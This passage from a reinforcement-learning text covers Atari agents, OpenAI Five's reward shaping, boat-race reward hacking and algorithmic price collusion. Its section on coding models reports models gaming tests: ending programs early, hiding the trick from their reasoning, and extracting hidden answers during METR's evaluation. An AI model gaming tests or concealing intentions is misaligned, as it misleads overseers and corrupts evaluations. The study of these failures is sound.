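The program also gives up very little by digging the tunnel. In training, a brick at the side earned the same reward as any other, so a program that only collected bricks already earned rewards for digging. If a strategy has to give up something now for a gain later, the tunnel barely counts as one. DQN did much worse in games where the rewards were harder to reach. In the 2013 tests it averaged 1,705 points in the submarine game Seaquest, against 28,010 for the human expert, and Mnih and colleagues thought such games needed strategies over longer periods. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before the first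 reward, the 2015 program scored zero.

### What watching the game can't settle

The plot supports the claim that the network anticipates reward, because its estimate rose before the extra bricks began to fall. Whether the network has a concept of tunnelling is a separate question. A player with that concept can use a gap on either side of the wall or in the middle. A network that has learned values for familiar screens might instead respond to the exact position of the missing bricks, the number of bricks left or the speed of the ball. These features tend to change together in ordinary play, so researchers have to alter the game to separate their effects.

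In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at Vicarious trained A3C, a policy-gradient program, on their own version of Breakout. One version of A3C received only the image, while another also received labels for the objects in it. After 200,000 frames on the standard game, they froze the policy and changed the layout.

The Schema Network, a system built for comparison, does plan. It learned rules about what causes what, such as that a ball hitting a brick gives a reward, and searched for actions that would lead to rewards under those rules. It trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version of Breakout and averaged 36.3 points on the standard game.

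| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Solid wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Raising the paddle a few pixels makes little difference to a person, and it made little difference to the Schema Network. The A3C scores are harder to interpret because Kansky and colleagues give none for the standard game, so the table doesn't show how far A3C's score fell. A3C was also trained on only a fiftieth of the frames that DQN had in 2013, and the figures are averages over the best two of five training attempts. Scores varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 20 points around the average of 0.6.

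Another of their experiments tests aiming more directly. They trained both systems on walls of randomly placed bricks, where six colours earned 1 point and two lost 1, until performance levelled off. Then they put all the good bricks in one half of the wall and all the bad bricks in the other. A system that had learned which colours earned points, and could aim, would send the ball to the good half. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.8. A3C showed no preference for either half, and averaged −3.8 from the image alone and 1.6 with labels.

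### Does the network look at the tunnel?

Researchers often use a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the image, to try to find out what a network responds to. One way to make one is to blur small patches of the image, one at a time, and measure how much the network's outputs change. Patches appear bright if blurring them changes the outputs a lot. In Breakout, the gap in the wall can be one of the brightest areas, which looks like evidence that the network has learned to aim at tunnels.

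Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested that inference in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They used a version of Breakout in which they could move any object, and an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. First they mirrored the bricks, so that the same gap appeared on the other side. Then they also mirrored the ball and the paddle, which leaves the problem the same except that left and right are swapped. The bright area did not appear on the mirrored gap in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways, the gap dimmed as it moved left and brightened as it moved right. The network's response depended heavily on where the gap was, so the brightness in the original image was not a response to tunnels in general.

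This result weakens one piece of evidence that the agent has a concept of tunnelling, but it doesn't show how the agent would have played. Atrey and colleagues measured brightness in the maps, not where the paddle sent the ball, and the maps don't always reflect how an agent plays. In Amidar, a maze game, the agent's maps lit up the score display. When they replaced the displayed score with random numbers, the agent played worse, but the maps hardly changed. So a network might use a mirrored gap even if the map doesn't show it. A better test would be to put gaps in many positions and count how often the agent sends the ball through them, compared with an agent that merely returns the ball.

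Few researchers had run such a test. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain what agents do, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

### Easier games, lower scores

A skilled player may do badly in an altered game because it is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore made Atari games easier, after programs had already beaten the human benchmark in all the standard ones. They changed values in the games' memory, for example to stop the cars in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, or to remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

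The tests covered DQN and several later programs, most of which had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. About 130 people took part in an online study of 15 games. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard programs, lost more than half its score on the altered version in 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse.

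In Pong, a program can play well for the wrong reason. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues, whose group had earlier found that agents relied on this clue, held the opponent still while the ball was coming towards the agent. This should make no difference to returning the ball, but performance dropped. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

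DeepMind's 2015 paper also plots action values for Pong. As the ball approaches, the value of moving the paddle away from it falls to −0.9, which correctly predicts the loss of a point. But the plot would look the same whether the network inferred the ball's path from the ball itself or from the opponent's paddle.

The comparison with people overstates the difference in some respects. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 altered games partly because most programs did badly on them, so the results don't show how often a random change would cause a failure. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the programs' policies were frozen. People were also still beginners at the original game, so they had more room to improve. Across a wider set of 17 games, IMPALA's average on the altered versions was still above the human benchmark. But none of this explains why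 a program that can cross a busy road would fail to cross an empty one, which suggests that it had learned something narrower than how to cross roads.

### Training on more varied games

A common reply is that these agents learned exactly what their training required. In standard Breakout the paddle is always at the same height, so training doesn't teach a network what to do when the height changes. On this view, varying the game during training would fix the problem.

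There is good evidence that this helps. In 2019 and 2020, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on games in which a program generates new levels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels played those levels well but unfamiliar ones much worse. The gap narrowed slowly as the number of training levels increased, and in CoinRun, one of these games, some of it remained even with 16,000 training levels.

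Changing the network's input can also help. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, and the best type lost only about 20% of its score overall. But most changes to the rules or to how objects moved still caused large drops.

Varied training doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what the designer intended. A3C trained on random arrangements of good and bad bricks and still didn't aim for the good half, although a longer run might have changed that. In CoinRun, an agent can handle new levels competently while following the wrong cue. Variation only removes the cues the designer thinks to vary. If the gaps in a Breakout wall appeared at random positions during training, their position would no longer predict reward, and the network would have to respond to something else about them.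 But if the paddle always stayed at the same height, moving it up a few pixels might still make the agent miss the ball.

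## Dota 2 and a boat race, where small acts are rewarded

In Breakout, a good shot breaks a brick within seconds. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and an early mistake may not matter until the end. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself, beat the reigning world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it with rewards for many small events, such as collecting gold or damaging a tower.

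Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base, and has to get past towers and barracks on the way. Computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march towards the enemy base, and heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Gold buys items and experience makes a hero stronger, so a team that collects more of both early has an advantage in later fights.

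OpenAI Five acted about 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 steps in a game, whereas chess usually takes 80 moves and Go 150. At each step the program received about 16,000 values describing what its team could see, and on average it had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero. Most actions combined a command, such as "attack", with a target. Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes. Unlike DQN's network, this one had a memory that carried over from one step to the next, so it could account for enemies who had moved out of sight.

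### Rewards for gold, health and towers

If winning had been the only reward, training would have had to divide the credit for one result among 20,000 steps by five heroes. OpenAI therefore added rewards and penalties for events that people who play the game generally consider good or bad. The team chose the weights at the start of the project from its own knowledge of Dota 2 and made only minor changes later. These are the main ones:

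| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | All five heroes |
| Destroying enemy barracks | 6 | All five heroes |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | All five heroes |
| Damaging the enemy ancient | Up to 5 | All five heroes |
| Regaining health | Up to 2 | One hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
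| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Landing the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | One hero |

Killing an enemy hero brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, so the penalty for the kill only reduces the total reward. The same is true of the final blow on a creep, which is worth about 0.4 after the deduction.

OpenAI then subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so one team could gain only what the other lost. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect rewards faster towards the end, so without this reduction, training would have concentrated on the late game. After 45 minutes, destroying a tower earned about a tenth of the amount in the table.

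Small rewards can add up to more than the reward for winning. Before these adjustments, a hero earns 5 points for winning and 6 for collecting 1,000 gold.

### Team spirit and a longer horizon

With five heroes, training also has to work out whose actions led to a reward. OpenAI controlled how much the heroes shared with a number it called team spirit, written τ:

r = (1 − τ) ρ + τ ρ̄

Here ρ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average, and r is the reward used in training. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2.

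OpenAI wanted the heroes to eventually share rewards fully (τ = 1), since the team wins or loses together. But early in training, full sharing would reward a hero whenever a distant teammate did something useful, which would obscure the effects of the hero's own actions. OpenAI therefore started τ at 0.3 while the heroes were learning to move and fight, and later raised it to 1.

It lengthened the discount horizon in a similar way. Berner and colleagues express the discount factor as a length of game time:

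H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. During training, H grew from 60 seconds to 840 seconds (14 minutes). A reward ten minutes away keeps about 0.005% of its size when H is 60 seconds and about 49% when H is 840 seconds.

To test whether the longer horizon helped, OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. Training used segments of only about 34 seconds of play, so a reward several minutes away could affect an action only through the value estimate at the end of a segment. Value moved back from the door to the key in the three squares in the same way.

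The longest horizon may not have been essential. In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and the network. Rerun's horizon never went above 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

### What the team learned to do

OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams in August 2018 at The International, Dota 2's world championship. Eight months later it beat the champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it at least once. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game, it won 99%.

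The matches used a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. The program bought items and improved abilities according to fixed rules written by OpenAI's engineers. It also received all the visible information at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it.

Early in training, OpenAI Five prioritized large group fights over collecting resources. It often won quickly if these fights went well, but it couldn't recover if the other team avoided them and grew stronger. Later it learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as professional teams do. It put pressure on the enemy when ahead, and avoided fights and collected gold when behind. It also moved heroes around the map more often than human teams do, and attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking.

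The reward table has no entry for concentrating gold on one hero or for avoiding a fight. Team spirit probably explains the concentration of gold. When τ is 1, a unit of gold earns the team the same reward whichever hero collects it, so the choice of hero affects only later rewards. If a strong hero can use the gold to win fights and destroy towers, letting that hero have it has a higher value.

Berner and colleagues say the shaped rewards probably affected how the program played. It earned points directly for collecting gold, so a retreat to collect more is less remarkable. In a smaller experiment, winning and losing were the only sources of reward, and the horizon was one hour. This agent learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program with hand-written rules and 254 for OpenAI Five when it beat OG. A difference of about 8 points means that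 the stronger side wins 80% of the time. The agent played the early game less well, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, so at least some of the teamwork can be learned from the final result alone.

OpenAI also looked for signs of intentions in the network's memory. It trained small additional networks to predict future events from that memory, such as whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the predicted chance that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then fell to zero after enemy heroes chased them away. The memory therefore contained information about what the heroes were likely to do soon. But someone who has watched many games can also predict an attack from the heroes' positions, so the result doesn't show that the program chose its actions by comparing possible futures.

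### Options, or actions that last many steps

Many researchers had expected that tasks of this length would need actions that last many steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended reinforcement learning to include options, which are policies that run for some time once the program chooses them. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009), in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, give the example of adding sugar to a drink. A person grasps a spoon, scoops up sugar, moves the spoon over the cup and tips it, but can choose all of this as a single act.

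An option has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. One option can also call others, so "make coffee" can include "add sugar". The program learns when to choose an option from a temporal-difference error that covers the whole time it ran:

δ = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ + γᵏ v(s′) − v(s)

Here s is the state in which the option started, s′ is the state in which it stopped, and k is the number of steps in between. One correction carries value back over all k steps. If a 300-step route consists of ten 30-step options, value can reach the start in ten passes instead of 300.

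Options also make the reward easier to find. Botvinick and colleagues describe a goal that takes a particular sequence of seven actions to reach. With two suitable options, the program has to make only two correct choices. If there are two alternatives at each choice, the number of possible sequences falls from 128 to four.

Suitable options are hard to find. A designer can write them by hand, or the program can try to learn them, but then several policies have to improve at once while each depends on the others. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) describes unstable training and hierarchies that collapse into a flat agent, which chooses one small action at a time. But the paper's experiments show that a hierarchy can improve learning through better credit assignment alone.

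Botvinick and colleagues wrote in 2009 that standard reinforcement learning eventually becomes infeasible as problems grow, because the time needed to explore rises faster and faster with the number of states and actions. By that reasoning, OpenAI Five's success was surprising, because it faced vastly more states and actions than the problems they discussed and did not use options, which group single actions into longer routines.

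The comparison has limits. OpenAI used a lot of computation, with up to 1,536 graphics processors to update the network and more than 80,000 processor cores to run the games. "Attack this tower" is also a larger action than a joystick move, and rewards for gold and towers break a long game into shorter tasks, much as Minsky proposed with subgoals. Berner and colleagues show that a flat policy can produce teamwork over many minutes if it has enough experience and frequent rewards. But they don't report training a version with options, so we can't tell from their results whether options would have made learning faster.

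### A bicycle and a boat

Frequent rewards can also teach a program the wrong thing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in circles.

Circling makes sense if the reward counts only the metres gained. Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses no points for moving away. On a circle 20 metres across, it gets up to 20 metres closer on one half of each lap and loses the same distance on the other. It earns about 20 points per lap without getting any nearer to the goal overall. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away would earn only 100 points in total.

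OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People who play it usually try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

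A simplified version shows why this is the better choice for a program that maximises the return. Suppose that finishing gives 10 points after a delay of 10 steps and ends the episode, while circling gives 1 point after every 3 steps for ever. With γ at 0.99, the returns are:

finish: 0.99¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 9.0

circle: 0.99³ + 0.99⁶ + 0.99⁹ + … = 0.99³ / (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 32.7

Circling earns more than finishing once the boat has hit 11 targets, which takes 33 steps. The designer would have to raise the reward for finishing from 10 points to more than 36 to make it the better choice. With γ at 0.9, finishing is worth 3.5 and circling only 2.7, so in this example a program with a shorter horizon would finish the race. The long horizon that helped OpenAI Five leads the program here to exploit the flawed reward by circling.

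The boat's behaviour is reward hacking, meaning that the program earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The fault was in OpenAI's assumption about the score, not in the learning. Timing the turns to match the targets takes skill, and giving up on finishing the race for a steady supply of points fits the definition of a strategy.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

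In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of reward shaping can't cause this problem. The designer gives each state a number, Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign, so that the potential rises as the bicycle gets closer. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then:

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is close to 1, the bicycle earns about 1 point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses about 1 point for each metre it moves away, so a complete circle earns almost nothing.

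The proof works by adding up the extra rewards over an episode, with the usual discounting. From a starting state s₀, they are:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. This continues along the whole sequence, so after n steps only two terms are left:

γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

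If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, which removes the first term. If it goes on for ever, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the term disappears, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the program does along the way. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best. In terms of action values:

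Q with shaping = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted number is the same for every action in a state, so the order of the actions doesn't change either.

In the three squares, suppose that every state in which the program holds the key has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, picking up the key earns an extra 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Stepping back to the middle earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, and reaching the door earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return for the key route is:

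0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81

This is the same as without shaping, but the program learns to prefer the route sooner. With a step size of 1, the entry for going left rises to 0.45 on the first pass, already above the 0.3 for going straight to the door. Without shaping, that took three passes.

A plain bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key would speed up learning too, but it could change which route is best. Without the bonus, and with γ at 0.5, the key route is worth 0.25, so the program should take the 0.3 at the door. The bonus would raise that value to 0.75, so the program would fetch the key. With the potential, the key route would still be worth 0.25.

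### What the theorem doesn't protect

The theorem is about the best policy, which training may never find. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding these rewards has the same effect on Q-learning as starting each entry in the table at the potential of its state, so a potential is the designer's first guess at the values. Given the same experience, both versions make the same corrections. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as the choice depends only on the differences between the entries for a state.

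A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if the starting values are below the true ones, the time a program needs to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the starting values are too high, the time grows much more slowly, at least where each action has a predictable result, because the entries for the actions the program has tried fall and it moves on to others. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the benefit of good shaping to the way it focuses exploration on a critical part of the state space.

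The theorem also takes the main reward as given. OpenAI trained the CoastRunners boat on the game's score, which consisted of points for targets, so circling was already the best policy under the main reward. Adding potential-based rewards would not have changed that. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as shaping rewards that changed the best policy, which fits if the main reward is for finishing the race.

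The theorem's guarantee didn't apply to OpenAI Five's rewards, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge. Heroes earned points for gaining gold but kept the points when they spent or lost the gold, so the points didn't depend only on a change in potential. The opponent is probably the main reason the program didn't collect gold for ever. A team that ignored its towers to collect gold would soon lose them to an opponent that was improving at the same rate, and because the enemy's rewards were subtracted from the team's own, every such loss reduced the team's reward. The CoastRunners boat had no opponent that could end the race or take its targets away.

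Good results with one substitute reward therefore don't show that substitutes are generally safe. A substitute reward is unhackable if a change of policy can never raise it while lowering the reward the designer cares about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) shows that when a program can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, a substitute is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is the same for every outcome. So a policy that exploits the substitute almost always exists, though training won't necessarily find it. Useful unhackable rewards do exist, however, for more limited sets of policies.

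### Language models that cheat on coding tasks

Language models that write programs are often rewarded for passing automated tests, which stands in for solving the problem just as hitting targets stood in for finishing the race. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to end a program before all the tests had run and still get credit for passing. When they added a penalty for reasoning that mentioned such tricks, the model learned to stop mentioning them in its reasoning but kept using them.

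Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a finished model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

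METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. In one case, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate of the time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

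| How cheating is scored | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If the longest tasks take a person about a day, a time horizon of 270 hours extrapolates far beyond anything in the test. Leaving out the attempts with cheating doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its best competitors at software and research tasks.

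The 11.3-hour figure may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. In the figure of more than 270 hours, finding an answer counts the same as working it out. Similarly, the boat's high score in CoastRunners correctly measured how many targets it hit but was a poor measure of how well it raced.

METR tested the model's behaviour but did not examine its training. The findings are consistent with training having rewarded similar shortcuts, but METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The findings don't settle whether the model wants reward for its own sake, a question that also arises with other trained agents. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6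 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report on the model also acknowledges cheating.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see. It took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, partly because OpenAI had avoided training the model on the content of its reasoning. Such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR said it might become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

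## Pricing programs whose behaviour looks like a cartel

Many firms let software set their prices. If the software learns by trial and error, the obvious reward is profit. Profit is also what the owner wants, whereas the CoastRunners boat went round in circles because its reward differed from what its designers wanted. But customers may suffer, because two competing programs, each rewarded only for its own profit, may learn to keep prices high together.

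Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that pricing programs can behave like a cartel in a simulated market. The programs made no explicit agreement, which is what competition law usually targets. They could not communicate, and their designers had not programmed them to cooperate.

Economists usually say that firms collude when each keeps its price high because the others would punish it for undercutting them. By this definition, two firms aren't colluding if they charge high prices only because neither has noticed that a lower price would earn more. To show that programs collude, researchers therefore have to find out why the prices stay high.

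### Two sellers and 15 prices

In each period of the simulation, two sellers choose their prices at the same moment from a list of 15, which runs in equal steps from 1.43 to 1.97. Each unit costs 1 to make. The products are similar but not identical, and some customers buy neither. The first seller's sales are:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The seller's reward is its own profit, (p₁ − 1) q₁. A lower price brings more sales, mostly taken from the rival, but less profit on each.

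The state consists of both sellers' prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. With 15 possible prices in each state, a seller's table has 3,375 entries. Each seller starts with no information about demand and updates its own table by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a step size of 0.15.

The programs set every price at random at first, and the share of random choices then shrinks towards zero. The convergence proofs for Q-learning don't cover this situation, because each seller's environment includes another program that is still learning. Nearly all sessions still settled on constant prices or a short cycle, but only after hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

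Two benchmarks help to interpret the result. If both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.473, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price of 1.925 gives the two sellers the highest joint profit. The collusion index measures where the average price lies between these benchmarks:

index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

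Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market and trained 1,024 pairs of sellers. Their index averaged 0.668, which means an average price of 1.473 + 0.668 × 0.452 ≈ 1.775, about 20% above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues measured profits instead and found that they rose 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The two results are consistent, because at a price of 1.775 each seller earns 0.322 per period, about 86% of the way from the competitive profit of 0.223 to the monopoly profit of 0.338.

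### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues used an impulse-response test to find out what kept prices up. They waited until the sellers had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period by charging the price that would earn it the most in that period. Afterwards, both sellers followed their learned policies again.

In the next period the rival cut its price too. A rival charging 1.78, for example, typically dropped to about 1.54. The seller that had been forced to cut its price also kept it low, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods.

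This response makes the cut unprofitable. If both sellers charge 1.775 and one cuts its price to 1.60, that seller earns 0.353 in that period instead of 0.322, a gain of 0.031. If both then charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, which is 0.072 less than before the cut. Discounted by one period, that loss is 0.068, already more than twice the gain, and the seller loses more while prices climb back. In the experiments, a forced price cut reduced the seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

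Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. Other results supported this. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, whereas prices that were merely settling back to their earlier level might be expected to rise straight away. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35, which makes later losses count for much less, reduced the profit gain from 85% to 16%. Sellers also priced almost competitively when their state left out past prices, which meant they could not react to a cut.

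"Punishment", like "fetch the key first", is an observer's description of what the tables produce. To test it, researchers have to check whether it also predicts what the sellers do in situations other than a forced price cut.

### A forced price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the policies of their 1,024 pairs, ran the same test, and found the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier behaviour. The researchers then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. Although this gives the rival more customers, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and then both sellers returned to their old prices.

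Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing in an earlier study. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) defend their interpretation in a short paper, *Algorithmic collusion*, replying that punishing a price rise is compatible with collusion. Under a grim trigger, for instance, a firm charges a high price until any firm raises or lowers its own, and then charges the competitive price for ever. They still find it puzzling that programs would learn such a response by trial and error.

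The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offers a simpler explanation. With learning off, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair. Because there are only 225 possible pairs, the sequence must eventually settle at one fixed pair or in a repeating cycle. Either outcome is called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of sellers, or 89.3%, all 225 price pairs led to the same attractor. These sellers would return to their usual prices after any disturbance, whatever its cause.

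For comparison, the researchers filled tables with random numbers. Pairs of these random tables had 3.4 attractors on average, and they returned to their earlier prices after a forced cut in 70% of trials, taking about 14 periods. The trained pairs returned in 99% of trials and took about five periods. Training made the return faster and more reliable, and trained pairs more often returned to high prices. But a return is weak evidence of punishment, because untrained pairs usually return too.

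*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (August 2026) reports a similar structure. In its maps of what sellers do after each pair of prices, all routes lead to one high-price state, and many pass through a central state with very low prices. The paper treats this detour as learned punishment, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso see much the same structure as evidence that prices would return to the high state anyway.

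A single attractor is compatible with either reading, as a smaller market shows. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that Q-learning had found in a market with six possible prices, from 0 to 5, and a monopoly price of 4. The rule charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last period or both charged 1, and otherwise 1. Two sellers with this rule return to 4 within two periods from any starting point, so they too have a single attractor. They would also respond to a price rise with a cut.

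Yet this rule does deter undercutting. The market has 60 customers and no costs, so two sellers charging 4 earn 120 each. One that undercuts at 3 earns 180, but in the next period both charge 1 and earn 30. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two periods are worth:

keep the price at 4: 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234

undercut at 3: 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5

After that, both charge 4 again, so undercutting loses 25.5. Normann and colleagues report that the rule can't be profitably exploited when it plays against itself.

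A table for the 15-price market is also large enough to hold a punishment rule, so if the trained sellers have no such rule, the table's size is not the reason. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two such rules by hand. One charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The other was a grim trigger that used its own last price to record whether it had already begun to punish. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the first rule punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped.

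### Sellers that meet a stranger

Each seller had learned against only one rival, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from different training runs. Across 2,000 random pairings, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, because neither had learned how to return to that price with its new partner.

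In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had also paired trained sellers with new rivals, but let them keep learning. Profit gains dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. They, too, concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific".

In another test, the trained sellers started at a cooperative price against a scripted rival with a grim trigger, which would charge the competitive price for the rest of the test once it was undercut. The sellers could have kept the cooperative price indefinitely, but 77% undercut the rival within four periods.

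These tests show that the sellers had not learned a general rule for dealing with competitors. A fixed policy can't adapt to a new competitor, just as the frozen Breakout agents couldn't adapt to a higher paddle. The tests are weaker evidence about the original pair, because a threat could work between those two sellers even if no other rival responded to it in the same way. To find out whether the original partners deter each other, researchers have to work out what one of them could gain by departing from its usual prices.

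### The most profitable deviation

The impulse-response test forces one seller to cut its price once, after which the seller returns to its learned policy and follows it through the price war. A seller trying to earn as much as possible would choose its later prices with the rival's reaction in mind. For example, it might pick a second price that leads the rival to raise its own price sooner.

The rival's policy is frozen, so its reply to each pair of prices is known. The other seller therefore faces a problem with 225 states, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best sequence of prices exactly by solving the Bellman equation. The single-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best deviation raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers had nothing to gain from deviating, and only one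 pair consisted of two such sellers.

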